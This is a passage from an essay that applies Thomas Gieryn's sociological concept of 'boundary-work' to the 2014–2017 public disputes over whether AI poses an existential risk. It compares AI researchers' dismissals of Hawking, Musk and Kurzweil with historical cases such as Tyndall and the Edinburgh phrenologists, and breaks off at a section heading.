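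Kelly gave a similar example that counts against his own conclusion. He admitted that the chance of a superhuman AI was greater than zero and compared it to an asteroid strike. He thought that people should support the B612 Foundation, which works to protect the Earth from asteroids, without letting the possibility govern everything else. Destruction from the sky is a biblical theme, yet Kelly did not call the fear of asteroids a religion. He apparently judged that fear by the evidence, and he could have treated the fear of AI the same way.

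Floridi made a sharper religious comparison in his Financial Times article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. He agreed with Hawking that full AI could end the human race, and added that the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. His point was that "if it arrives, we are in trouble" is no reason to worry without some reason to think it will arrive. An angry reply in The Next Web (2016) objected that something that has not happened yet can still happen. This missed his argument, because Floridi had already granted that superintelligence was logically possible.

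A better reply to Floridi is that three-quarters of the Fellows in Etzioni's poll of AI researchers expected superintelligence eventually, though most of them thought it was at least 25 years away. Floridi could answer that they were guessing, but he would then be disagreeing with specialists about their own field, and his comparison with the Four Horsemen would no longer support his argument.

Horgan put the genetic argument, which judges a belief by its origins, to Yudkowsky. He had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracted people from problems such as war and climate change, and he asked Yudkowsky why that view was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to predict facts about the world "by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whether or not machines can improve themselves, so finding escapists among the believers is weak evidence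 either way.

He then described the fact that matters. Suppose that an AI improves itself by some amount δ, and that this makes it clever enough to find a further improvement of size *k* × δ, then another of size *k*² × δ, and so on. The total improvement is

δ × (1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …).

If *k* is one half, each improvement is half the size of the one before, and the total never exceeds twice the first. If *k* stays at 1.5, the tenth improvement is about 38 times as large as the first. The value of *k* depends on how hard it is to find better algorithms, so nobody can work it out by asking what believers hope for.

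Both sides had some evidence about *k*. Yudkowsky pointed to computer chess, where he saw no sign of diminishing returns on effort after programs passed the human level. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more work, so levels arrive at a steady rate. Kelly saw that this was nearly the opposite of an explosion. Neither piece of evidence is strong. People improved the chess programs, and chess has fixed rules and a clear result. Kurzweil gave an estimate rather than a measurement. Still, this was the most useful part of Kelly's article, and he could have written it without mentioning religion.

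The origin of a belief does matter in some circumstances. In the same interview, Yudkowsky gave the example of Mormons, who he said are told to expect a burning feeling in the heart as a sign that the Book of Mormon is true. People who expect such a feeling may well have it even if the book is false, so the feeling is very poor evidence. Criticising the origin of the belief is fair here because the feeling was the evidence for it.

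By the same rule, a listener may discount a conviction about AI if the person who asks others to trust it would probably have held it anyway. Musk asked the governors for this kind of trust in 2017. Kurzweil's dates deserve similar caution because he hopes never to die and predicts that the means to avoid death will arrive while he might still be alive. Wishful thinking explains such hopes much better than it explains a fear of extinction, although a frightened person may enjoy feeling important.

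Discounting someone's word removes a reason to believe a claim but doesn't supply a reason to believe the opposite. If a woman dreams that a bridge will collapse, the dream gives her no evidence either way, and she would need an engineer to find out whether the bridge is sound.

Motives can also affect an argument that does not rest on anyone's word. People who want a conclusion tend to stop looking for mistakes once they reach it, so a long argument by enthusiasts may contain a flaw that none of them tried to find. A layperson who cannot check the argument has reason to ask whether anyone who wanted it to be wrong has examined it. By 2017 Etzioni and Brooks had looked for flaws and thought they had found some. Hinton and Bengio, who changed their minds in 2023, had little to gain from concluding that their life's work might be deadly.

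## How scientists draw a public line around their field

Some critics said that Hawking and Musk did not work in AI, and others said that the fear of superintelligence was a religion. Both groups were telling the public whom it could ignore. Scientists have long made such statements, a practice the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn named "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). They pick out characteristics of science, such as its methods or values, and use them to build a "social boundary" that excludes some other activity. They do this when they address the public or politicians, often to gain money or authority, or to keep officials from interfering.

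Gieryn wrote mainly about the line between science and non-science. Hawking was a scientist, so Brooks's remark put him outside AI rather than outside science. But Gieryn expected scientists to use the same style to separate disciplines or specialties from each other, so his concept can cover this case too.

### Philosophers' tests and everyday practice

Philosophers had long looked for a fixed test of what counts as science. Karl Popper's, the best known, counts a theory as scientific only if some observation could refute it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, most people who work on the question now agree that this test fails. Boudry (2013) describes two of the difficulties in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*. A theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions, so when a prediction fails, scientists can often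 blame one of those assumptions instead of the theory. The test also counts the claim that the Earth is six thousand years old as scientific, because evidence could refute it and has. In 1983, the year of Gieryn's paper, the philosopher Larry Laudan declared the question of what counts as science uninteresting and intractable, and advised people to stop using words such as "pseudo-science".

Gieryn pointed out that people separate science from non-science every day without philosophers' help. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. He therefore asked how people make these distinctions in practice and what they gain from them. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), he looked at further disputes, including those over cold fusion and organic farming, and found no stable criteria that separate science from everything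 else.

### Tyndall against the clergy and the engineers

Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, who lectured on science at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. British scientists had few jobs and poor laboratories at the time. Tyndall wanted more public support for scientists, but two other groups stood in the way.

One was the clergy, who had great authority over education and how people explained natural events. During a cattle plague in 1865 and a cholera epidemic in 1866, the Church of England held national prayers at the government's request. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871, clergymen gave the credit to prayer. Tyndall supported a proposal to test whether prayer worked. The nation would pray for the patients of one hospital, and doctors would compare the death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal caused a furious argument.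 When he argued against the clergy, Tyndall described science as useful and empirical, and said scientists were willing to abandon any idea that the facts contradicted. He said religion belonged to poetry and emotion.

The other group was the engineers. They had produced steam engines and telegraphs, apparently without much help from scientists, so many Britons saw no reason to spend money on science. Tyndall set science apart from engineering by describing it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Brewers, for example, had learned from experience how to make good beer but did not know why their methods worked, so they could not find the cause when a batch went sour. He said inventors wanted to make money, while scientists wanted knowledge. When people demanded practical results from science, he asked what the practical value of Homer's *Iliad* was.

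Each description suited the obstacle Tyndall faced. The Prime Minister, William Gladstone, often argued that industrialists could pay for research because they would profit from it, so Tyndall needed a case for public money that did not depend on profit. He did not always persuade the government. He advised it on lighthouses from 1866, but resigned in protest in 1882 because it preferred its engineers' advice. Still, by 1914 public spending on civil research had reached £2 million.

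### The phrenologists of Edinburgh

Phrenologists believed that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that a larger organ means a stronger faculty. They claimed they could judge a person's character by feeling the bumps on the skull. Their leading advocate in Edinburgh, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies made three complaints against him.

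Combe's critics said he put a religious and political mission ahead of the search for facts, and Combe did claim that phrenology provided the philosophical basis for true Christianity. They also said his theories were too vague to test. Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. When the philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Finally, the critics accused him of bypassing the experts and appealing to the public. Hamilton challenged him to "produce a single practical anatomist" who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the anatomists had already made up their minds, compared himself to Galileo and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

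The anatomists won. Combe did not get the university's chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts would not let phrenologists use its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let him form a phrenology section. Physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas about the brain but did not accept Combe as a colleague.

Hamilton defended the anatomists' authority although he was not an anatomist, just as Calo, a law professor, defended the authority of AI researchers in 2017.

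### The 1982 report on secrecy

By the 1980s American scientists had authority and money, and Gieryn's last example is about their efforts to keep control of both. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was building better weapons with the help of American research. In August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optical engineering conference in San Diego, partly because Soviet scientists were attending.

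That September a panel of the National Academy of Sciences published a report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The panel argued that universities do basic research, which produces knowledge about nature rather than instructions for building hardware, and that very little military technology had therefore leaked through them. It blamed the leaks on equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and concluded that the government should leave nearly all university research alone. But the panel also wrote that American leadership in technology depended on science, and complained that federal funding of universities had hardly grown for 15 years.

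Gieryn observed that the panel distinguished sharply between basic and applied science when it wanted to avoid controls, but blurred the distinction when it wanted money. He did not think the panel had necessarily contradicted itself, because basic knowledge can turn into technology over time.

### What the concept describes

Gieryn concluded that professions use boundary work for three purposes. They expand their authority into areas others claim, as Tyndall did. They expel rivals by calling them amateurs or pseudo-scientists, as the anatomists did. They protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for any harm that comes from their work, as the Academy's panel did.

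The term "boundary work" describes how a statement is used in a contest for authority, and a statement used this way can still be true. Hamilton's measurements were evidence against phrenology even though the anatomists had reputations and jobs to protect. Gieryn also left it to the public and its legislators to decide whether the panel's advice was good for national security.

The term also does not mean that the speaker is insincere. Gieryn wrote that nobody could accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of "bad faith". Science is both practical and theoretical, so Tyndall could honestly stress its practical side to the clergy and its theoretical side to the engineers. Rejecting Brooks's objection only because it was convenient for AI researchers would be a genetic argument, the same mistake as rejecting the fear of AI because it resembles a religion.

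### Sorting the statements of 2014–2017

The table sorts some of the critics' statements by purpose.

| Purpose | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expelling rivals | LeCun and Wang on Kurzweil; Brooks on Hawking and Rees; Hassabis on celebrities; Calo on Musk, Hawking and Bostrom | The critic denies that certain people are fit to speak about AI |
| Protecting autonomy | Brooks and Brady on regulation | The critic says that the field has no need of outside control |
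| Expanding authority | Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows | The critic treats AI researchers as the experts on threats to humanity |
| Ordinary disagreement | Schank on Watson; Walsh on timing | The same reasons would apply to a warning from inside AI |

Kurzweil's case most resembles Combe's. Kurzweil claimed a place in the field and had a large popular following, and LeCun and Wang denied that his work counted. Hawking never claimed to be an AI researcher, so nobody could expel him from the field. Brooks was excluding him from the smaller group of people whom the public should consult about AI.

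Brooks's remark was also, in effect, a claim to wider authority for his field. In 2014 no profession had established authority over the question of whether machines might one day destroy humanity, and Bostrom had written far more about it than most roboticists had. Yet Brooks suggested that people who build AI understood it better. Etzioni went further when he presented his poll of AAAI Fellows as the experts' verdict on the danger. Even his critics, Dafoe and Russell, answered him with a survey of AI researchers.

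The clearest attempts to protect autonomy came at the robotics event in July 2017, in reply to Musk's call for regulation. Axios reported that Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, told the audience that the real worry was the unnecessary stoking of fears about a dystopian future. Pratt thus saw the problem in the people giving the warnings rather than in the technology. Brooks similarly turned the question of regulation back on Musk by proposing to talk about Teslas.

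Brooks's 2014 essay has something in common with the Academy's report. He called AI "a tool", and people usually hold a tool's user responsible for what happens, just as the panel blamed those who sold or stole technology and not the researchers. On Robohub he also wrote of the "undeniable progress" in AI while arguing that dangerous AI was very far off. Together, these claims make a case for supporting the field without controlling it. The resemblance is only partial, because both claims may have been true and Brooks was not asking for money in the essay.

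A statement does not count as boundary work just because it opposes regulation. Etzioni's joke about the Pacific Ocean expressed an opinion about policy, not about who belonged in the field. A critic can also try to exclude people from a field without defending its autonomy. Calo did this when he dismissed Musk, Hawking and Bostrom as untrained, because he wanted policymakers to pay more attention to the harms that AI was already causing.

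Some harsh criticism disputed claims about AI without questioning anyone's right to make them. Edward Moore Geist, a researcher at Stanford, wrote that Bostrom's book offered an unworkable answer to a problem that "probably does not exist", but that Bostrom and Musk were right to treat the ethics of AI as a serious and immediate concern, according to Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2017 John Giannandrea, who led AI at Google, called the leap to superhuman intelligence "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible". When Slashdot's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover* carried his remark, an anonymous reader who claimed to have studied AI for over 15 years did draw a boundary around the field, writing that Musk "can't speak from any experience".

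A few statements are hard to classify. In *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), Etzioni said he had been an active researcher for more than 20 years and asked why he was not afraid. He then argued, on grounds that do not depend on his experience, that the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy by assuming that a clever machine will have a will of its own. He used his experience to give his opinion weight, but not to disqualify Hawking or Musk, whom he had just quoted.

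People who feared AI did boundary work too, though the best example is from 2021. Yampolskiy called some of his opponents "deniers" and listed "non-experts" and "wrong experts" among the types of AI risk sceptic. He claimed for safety researchers the kind of authority that Brooks had claimed for people who build products. Boundary work can also have some evidence behind it. Field later repeated Yampolskiy's point that skill in developing AI does not amount to expertise in safety, and found that 58 per cent of the AI experts he surveyed were unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work too hard for them to check directly.

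### Whether the criteria shifted as Tyndall's did

AI researchers' tests of expertise varied much as Tyndall's descriptions of science did. Brooks judged expertise by working products, which Hawking and Rees did not have. LeCun and Wang looked for influential papers, and Kurzweil had none. Etzioni criticised Musk for investing in AI, much as Tyndall had accused inventors of caring about money.

But Tyndall was one man who changed his description of science to suit his opponent, whereas several people proposed the tests of AI expertise. Brooks had spent years selling robots and LeCun had made his name through research, so each may simply have named the kind of work he knew best.

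Deciding between these explanations requires seeing how the same researcher judges several people. LeCun's interview comes closest. He faulted Kurzweil for his lack of influential papers but spoke kindly of Musk, who had published no research on AI, which suggests that he did not apply the same rule to everyone. But his interviewer had asked about the Singularity, on which Kurzweil presented himself as an authority, so it made more sense to ask what Kurzweil had contributed.

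Even if researchers chose their tests to suit their targets, they were not necessarily dishonest. AI is both a science and a branch of engineering, and a person can know a lot about one and little about the other.

### Calling a view a religion

Calling someone's view a religion is different from calling that person an outsider, and a distinction Boudry draws helps explain why. Boudry thinks Laudan gave up on the philosophers' problem because Laudan confused two kinds of line. A territorial line separates one respectable subject from another, such as science from philosophy. Boudry thinks these lines matter little, and he compares drawing them to separating the flour from the sugar in a cake. A normative line separates what people should believe from what they should not, such as science from pseudoscience.

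Critics who said "They don't work in AI" were drawing a territorial line. Physics is a respectable subject, and Hawking could have crossed the line by learning enough about AI. Saying "It's a religion" draws a normative line, because it means that nobody has good reason to believe the claim. That objection applies to Russell as much as to Hawking, and neither could overcome it by doing more technical work.

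The Edinburgh anatomists brought both charges against Combe, saying that no expert supported him and that his purpose was really religious. So there is a precedent for expelling someone from science by calling their aims religious. Combe had made the religious charge easy by offering phrenology as a foundation for Christianity, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not offer their work as a foundation for any faith.

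The people who compared AI risk with religion were also in a different position from the anatomists. Gieryn's 1983 definition of boundary work covers scientists who promote or defend their own profession. Lanier, a computer scientist, might qualify. Kelly, Horgan, Floridi and Cegłowski did not do AI research, so none of them was defending his own profession. Gieryn took a broader view in his later book, writing that scientific claims win or lose much of their credibility in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms, where people use mental maps of knowledge to decide whom to believe. Anybody can try to redraw such a map. Cegłowski's talk at a conference in Zagreb counts as boundary work only in this looser sense, because he was a web developer and his profession did not stand to gain from it.

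The comparison is closer to Gieryn's original meaning when researchers apply it to other researchers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra of Harvard, who studies the inner workings of AI models, likened academics' suspicion of safety research to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the subject as "very fringe". University computer science departments have since begun to take it up, and Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic". This change fits Gieryn's view that the boundaries of science shift over time.

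### A case that would not fit

The main objection to Gieryn's concept of boundary work is that it can apply to almost anything, and a label that fit every statement would be uninformative. Anyone who claims to know something implies that other people know less. A doctor who corrects a patient could be protecting the authority of medicine, and a critic who avoids mentioning credentials could be trying to look more scientific than one who does.

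Some uses of the term "boundary-work" are very broad. *Towards a socioeconomics of hype* (2026) uses a version of it to explain moral judgments about money and the sense of urgency people feel in their work in the AI business. Gieryn's own paper may also be an example of boundary-work. He described the philosophers' debate about science as "seemingly interminable" and offered a sociologist's way out, which expands the authority of sociology into an area that philosophers claimed.

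A sociologist studying the dispute over AI may also draw a line around the field. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) examined the warnings of 2014–2018 and wrote that the famous commentators' knowledge of AI "remains questionable".

Boundary work is a more useful concept with stricter conditions. A statement should count only if the speaker addresses the public or its officials, names some quality that one group has and another lacks, and uses that difference to settle who deserves belief, money or control. Schank's argument about Watson does not meet these conditions, because he talked about what a machine could not do, not what Hawking had failed to study. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) does not meet them either. It praised Brooks for "dispelling common myths" about current AI and warned readers against two stereotypes, the mad scientist with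 a robot army and the naive technophobe who is afraid of one.

Gieryn also made the causal claim that scientists choose whichever description of science best serves their profession. A researcher who applied the same test to allies and opponents, or who gave authority away, would be evidence against this. There are some examples. Etzioni treated Bostrom's training in philosophy as suitable for the question, although Bostrom disagreed with him. Fei-Fei Li, responding in Discover to Musk's speech, wanted people from every walk of life to help develop AI rather than leave it to the experts.

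Hassabis is a harder case. In January 2017 he sat on a panel with Russell, Bostrom, Musk and Kurzweil at a Future of Life Institute meeting in Asilomar, California, where geneticists had gathered in 1975 to discuss whether their own work might harm the world. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017) described all the panellists as "renowned AI experts" and reported that they agreed unanimously that superintelligence was possible. Two months later, in Cambridge, Hassabis complained about famous people who commented on AI while knowing very little about it.

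Gieryn's theory might explain the difference, because it is about what scientists tell the public, and The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) describes the Asilomar meeting as private. But Hassabis may also have thought Musk was worth talking to and still wished he would say less to reporters.

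## Why researchers drew the line where they did

Gieryn argued that scientists describe their field in whatever way serves it best, but his theory does not show what AI researchers thought they had to lose between 2014 and 2017. Researchers and their employers may have acted out of interest, fearing regulation, bad publicity or lost funding. They may also have been under professional strain. AI had been through several "winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, and it had only just won respect for deep learning, so researchers may have resisted any talk of superintelligence. Or they may sincerely have thought that famous people were misleading the public, and wanted to correct them.

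One person can have all three motives, but each predicts somewhat different behaviour.

| Explanation | When researchers should object | Whom they should criticise | How they should treat Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | When someone calls for regulation | People who frighten the public, but not optimists | As a threat, like the other warners |
| Professional strain | When superintelligence gets attention | Optimists and pessimists | As an embarrassment, because he makes the subject respectable |
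| Sincere correction | When someone makes a mistake about AI | Optimists and pessimists | As a colleague whose arguments need an answer |

### Fear of regulation and bad publicity

July 2017 is weaker evidence for the interests explanation than it looks. Musk asked the governors for regulation on the 15th, and within days Brooks, Domingos, Etzioni and Kambhampati had all criticised him. But the speech was also Musk's most alarming public warning, so researchers who cared only about the alarm would have spoken up in the same week. The timing also depended partly on journalists, because Discover invited its experts to comment and TechCrunch's interviewer raised the subject of Musk with Brooks.

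Researchers also made the objection when nobody was asking for regulation. LeCun and Wang dismissed Kurzweil, who wanted AI to arrive sooner, and Hassabis complained about celebrities four months before Musk met the governors. In July 2017, Brooks named Hawking and Rees as people who "don't work in AI", but he answered Musk's request for regulation with a different argument, that there was nothing yet to regulate.

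A parliamentary hearing is a better test because MPs can change the law. On 24 May 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began taking evidence on robotics and AI. According to its *Oral evidence* (2016), the chair opened by quoting Musk on "summoning the demon" and asked Nick Jennings, an AI professor, what was realistic. Jennings replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away". He said nothing about Musk's qualifications, and he wanted public discussion to start at once. He thought Britain had handled embryo research well because it consulted people early, and genetically modified crops badly because it did not.

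The other witnesses did not resist regulation either. Philip Nelson, chair of the body representing Britain's research councils, expected the field to need standards and regulations, and compared them to the rules that make people comfortable about flying. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the Atomic Energy Authority, agreed there should be standards and thought public bodies would generally write them. The interest Nelson did pursue was funding. He proposed a national institute and warned that South Korea had been investing $100 million a year. Four witnesses are a small sample, and people probably choose their words more carefully in Parliament than on Twitter. Still, if interests explained the objection, it should have been common in this setting, but nobody on the panel made it.

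There is better evidence that researchers feared bad publicity. Bengio said in 2015 that fear-mongering might put off investors and students. Fei-Fei Li, who led AI research in Google's cloud business, told Discover in July 2017 that all walks of life should have a say in AI. Later that year, Google was negotiating a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) quotes a leaked email in which Li told colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" when they publicised the deal. Li feared that the press would seize on AI weapons, and reminded them of a recent comment by Musk that AI might cause a third world war. The email shows that a leading researcher saw Musk's warnings as part of a publicity problem, which her public statements did not reveal, but it does not show that she dismissed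 him for commercial reasons.

Fear of losing money is a less convincing explanation, because investment in AI grew quickly during the years of the warnings. Galanos cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that venture capital and private equity firms invested between $5 billion and $8 billion in AI in 2016, more than three times as much as in 2013. Galanos suggests that the warnings may even have helped investment, since bad publicity can increase sales of a little-known product by making people aware of it.

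The interests explanation fits the warnings about AI and their dismissal equally well, so it is not much help in deciding why anyone made either. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* applies it to those who give the warnings, arguing that talk of catastrophe draws policymakers' attention away from proven risks. Its example is the hyperloop, a system of passenger capsules that Musk promoted in 2013, allegedly to block a plan for high-speed trains in California. Yampolskiy looks for the root causes of scepticism about AI risk and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers, which makes sense only if the sceptics are wrong.

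### Memories of the AI winters

Galanos dates one AI winter roughly from the early 1970s to the early 1980s, and another from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s. Before the first winter, researchers had promised results that they did not deliver. The mathematician James Lighthill's critical report to the British government damaged the field in Britain, and the American military's research agency cut its support for AI at universities.

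Many researchers responded by dropping the name. In the 1980s a British government programme funded AI as "intelligent knowledge-based systems". One researcher told Galanos that "people in AI hated" the label, "but we still took the money". Hinton did not mention AI in his influential 1986 work on training neural networks, and the term was also absent from the 2009 papers that introduced ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which deep learning later had its breakthrough. A language-software specialist who took a master's degree in 2000 could have had "artificial intelligence" on her certificate but chose "informatics" because AI sounded old-fashioned.

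LeCun himself warned of another AI winter in the February 2015 interview in which he criticised Kurzweil. He disliked hearing that deep learning works just like the brain, because such descriptions lead to hype. He said AI had been through several winters because "people claimed things they couldn't deliver", and he thought inflated expectations among investors and funding agencies could bring another.

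This is the best direct evidence for professional strain, because a leading researcher stated the worry himself. But LeCun was complaining about people who oversold AI, not people who feared it, so his worry explains his harshness towards Kurzweil better than anyone's harshness towards Hawking. The two cases are connected because anyone who says that AI may soon be able to destroy humanity is also making a large claim about what AI can do, but Hawking was not promising a product that he might fail to deliver.

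The winters may also have been milder than people remember. Galanos argues that they mostly affected the label "AI", while the work continued under other names. One interviewee, who had studied AI and then worked as a research assistant in the middle of the second winter, hadn't noticed it and first heard of the AI winters from Galanos. If strain is the right explanation, researchers who lived through a winter should have been more dismissive of the warnings than younger colleagues, but nobody seems to have compared the two groups.

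Many of the 25 British specialists whom Galanos interviewed between 2017 and 2019 said that hype harmed their work, but many also admitted that they overstated their promises to get grants. One roboticist described a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. Her group advised him not to promise speech recognition, because it did not work on children's voices. But the reviewers at an internal competition for permission to apply for funding would not approve his proposal unless he promised it. Researchers in this position had good reason to resent inflated claims, but they could not always avoid making them.

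### Correcting the public

AI researchers had some basis for believing that newspapers misled people about their work. In January 2018 a team at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh lent a supermarket a humanoid robot called Pepper. It could not hear customers over the background noise, and after a week the owners asked the team to take it back. The first local report was balanced. The next day the Mirror announced that the shop had "FIRED" a robot that scared customers, and the Times and the Telegraph ran similar headlines. Two researchers told Galanos that the robot's manufacturer then complained to them about the bad publicity. The story gave them reason both to correct the press and to protect their own interests, so the two motives are hard to separate.

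If the sincere-correction explanation is right, researchers should have rebuked optimists too, as LeCun and Wang did. This counts against the interests explanation, because Kurzweil's enthusiasm was unlikely to lead to regulation. But it is consistent with the professional-strain explanation, because researchers afraid of another AI winter would also want to quieten Kurzweil.

Some researchers said what the mistake was and others did not, which is one way to tell these two explanations apart. Brooks did in 2016, when he explained why people overestimate a program that plays chess well, and Jennings gave the committee his view of the timescale. Hassabis and Domingos said that others knew too little but gave no example.

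Two exchanges in 2018 also don't look much like sincere attempts to correct someone. Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, argued in The Atlantic that AI might change how people think and what they value. Etzioni asked him on Twitter if he wanted to hear Etzioni's thoughts on the Vietnam War. LeCun suggested that people who are used to power worry about robots taking over because taking over is their own job. These are good jokes, but readers would not have learned from them what Kissinger had got wrong.

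The other exchange concerned Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had published a list of ten weaknesses of deep learning. Marcus was trying to lower expectations, as LeCun had wanted to do in 2015, and Galanos reports that LeCun did not dispute the criticisms. Yet LeCun wrote that the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had ever made was "exactly zero". Marcus should have been an ally if LeCun wanted only to correct exaggeration. LeCun's reaction makes more sense if he was also defending deep learning's reputation, though he may simply have been tired of a critic who offered no solutions.

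The best evidence that researchers were sincerely trying to correct what they saw as errors came in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds about the danger. If they had played it down only to protect their field, they would have had little reason to reverse themselves just as the field was becoming enormously valuable.

### Russell and the split within AI

Stuart Russell worked in AI, so critics could not dismiss him as an outsider. If they objected to Hawking and Musk only because the two lacked expertise, they should have taken Russell's warnings seriously, and some did. Schmidhuber called his concerns reasonable, and when Russell and Dafoe attacked Etzioni's poll, Etzioni defended it as data and did not question Russell's standing.

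Other critics left him out. In 2017 Brooks gave Hawking and Rees as his examples, and Calo wrote that the warnings came "almost exclusively" from untrained people. The interests and strain explanations would predict this omission, because leaving out the best-qualified person on the other side makes the rest easier to dismiss. The omission also has an innocent explanation, since Hawking and Musk were famous and reporters kept asking about them.

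A third response was to narrow the definition of an expert. A machine-learning researcher who joined the field early in the deep-learning boom has described how colleagues reacted to Russell, who had begun to speak about the danger at a conference panel in 2013. They dismissed him as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", by which they meant more or less everything that came before machine learning, even though his textbook has chapters on machine learning. The label treated Russell as an outsider to the field, just as "They don't work in AI" treated Hawking.

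The insult came from an old quarrel between symbolic AI and neural networks. Symbolic AI, the dominant approach for decades, builds programs that reason with explicit rules, while neural networks learn from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple kind of network had severe limits. The two camps argued about ideas and also competed for money. One of Galanos's interviewees called the first collapse "a winter of nobody winning" and thought this rivalry had helped cause it.

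*The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a later talk by Galanos, centres on the quarrel between symbolic and neural-network researchers. According to Galanos, symbolic researchers remembered the AI winters, often criticised the warnings about extinction, and belittled neural networks as advanced statistics. Neural-network researchers had avoided the name "AI" because of the quarrel and a fear of unrealistic expectations. They took it up again once their methods began to succeed, and Hinton's return to the label helped make "neural networks" and "AI" synonymous to the public.

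Schank, who came from the symbolic side and thought the fear of thinking machines was silly, fits this account. LeCun and Brooks do not, because both made their names with alternatives to symbolic AI. Russell fits even less well, since people placed him on the symbolic side while he was giving the warning. The split between symbolic AI and its alternatives therefore does not explain who was worried. It may explain why Russell's reputation counted for less among deep-learning researchers than an outsider would expect, and why Hinton's warning in 2023 was harder for them to ignore.

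The same machine-learning researcher remembers the atmosphere improving by about 2016, after a widely read paper on concrete problems in AI safety and the first workshop on the subject at a leading machine-learning conference. Bengio, who had treated the concern as nonsense, came to think that a few people should work on it. Andrew Ng, another leader in deep learning, still compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When the researcher told strangers at conferences about trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that this was cool and start describing their own work. The researcher felt that they were politely changing the subject, as they might with a member of a cult.

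This is one person's memory, written down years later by someone who has long wanted colleagues to take the danger seriously, and nobody can check the private conversations it describes. But it suggests a possibility that none of the three explanations covers. Most researchers may have been busy writing papers on other subjects and hardly thought about the warnings, so they had no strong motive to dismiss them. In that case, the people who attacked Hawking and Musk in public were a small and unusually outspoken group, and we can infer little about the field as a whole from their motives.

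### The study of "expanding experts"

Galanos's 2019 article is the most direct attempt to trace how the famous warnings spread. Galanos calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who extended its authority to another. The article includes a chronology of their statements in the press from 2014 to 2018, along with Tegmark and Bill Gates's support for Hawking and Musk in 2014. Galanos then looked for the effects of these statements in policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States.

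Three of the documents appeared in October 2016. All called for close attention to the ethics and law of AI, but the Americans wanted researchers and private companies to work together, the Europeans wanted early rules and advisory committees, and the British wanted to coordinate regulation with industrial development. Other scholars thought that the three teams had probably worked independently. Galanos suspected some hidden common influence, and found that the documents drew on prestigious commentators with little or no expertise in AI and that the teams had hardly consulted AI specialists.

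Galanos recommends that governments include AI experts when they make policy on AI. Galanos also calls for research into the links between the famous commentators and the new institutes that study the future, noting that Bostrom founded one of the four best-known institutes and had a formal role in the other three.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) gives these findings some support. It quotes "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" as warning that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The chair had opened the first hearing with Musk's remark about summoning the demon. Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge centre and Tegmark's institute, the kind of network Galanos wanted someone to investigate, had sent the committee joint written evidence.

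But AI experts did contribute to the inquiry. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee received 67 written submissions, visited DeepMind and questioned 12 witnesses, among them Jennings and Stephen Muggleton, who represented the AAAI. In June it also heard from Michael Osborne, who taught machine learning at Oxford. The MPs who wrote the report were not specialists, but members of such committees seldom specialise in the subjects they investigate. The "others" in the Hawking quotation also included Russell, so an AI expert helped to write the article behind one of the most quotable signs of a non-expert's influence.

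Hawking and Musk evidently helped to put AI on politicians' agenda, but the evidence that they shaped what politicians did about it is much weaker. The British report's summary covers bias, transparency, testing, jobs and skills, and does not mention superintelligence. According to AlgorithmWatch, American government documents from 2016 never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In 2018 a House of Lords committee went further and wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* criticised that passage for neglecting existential risk.

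### Whether the study helps to draw the boundary

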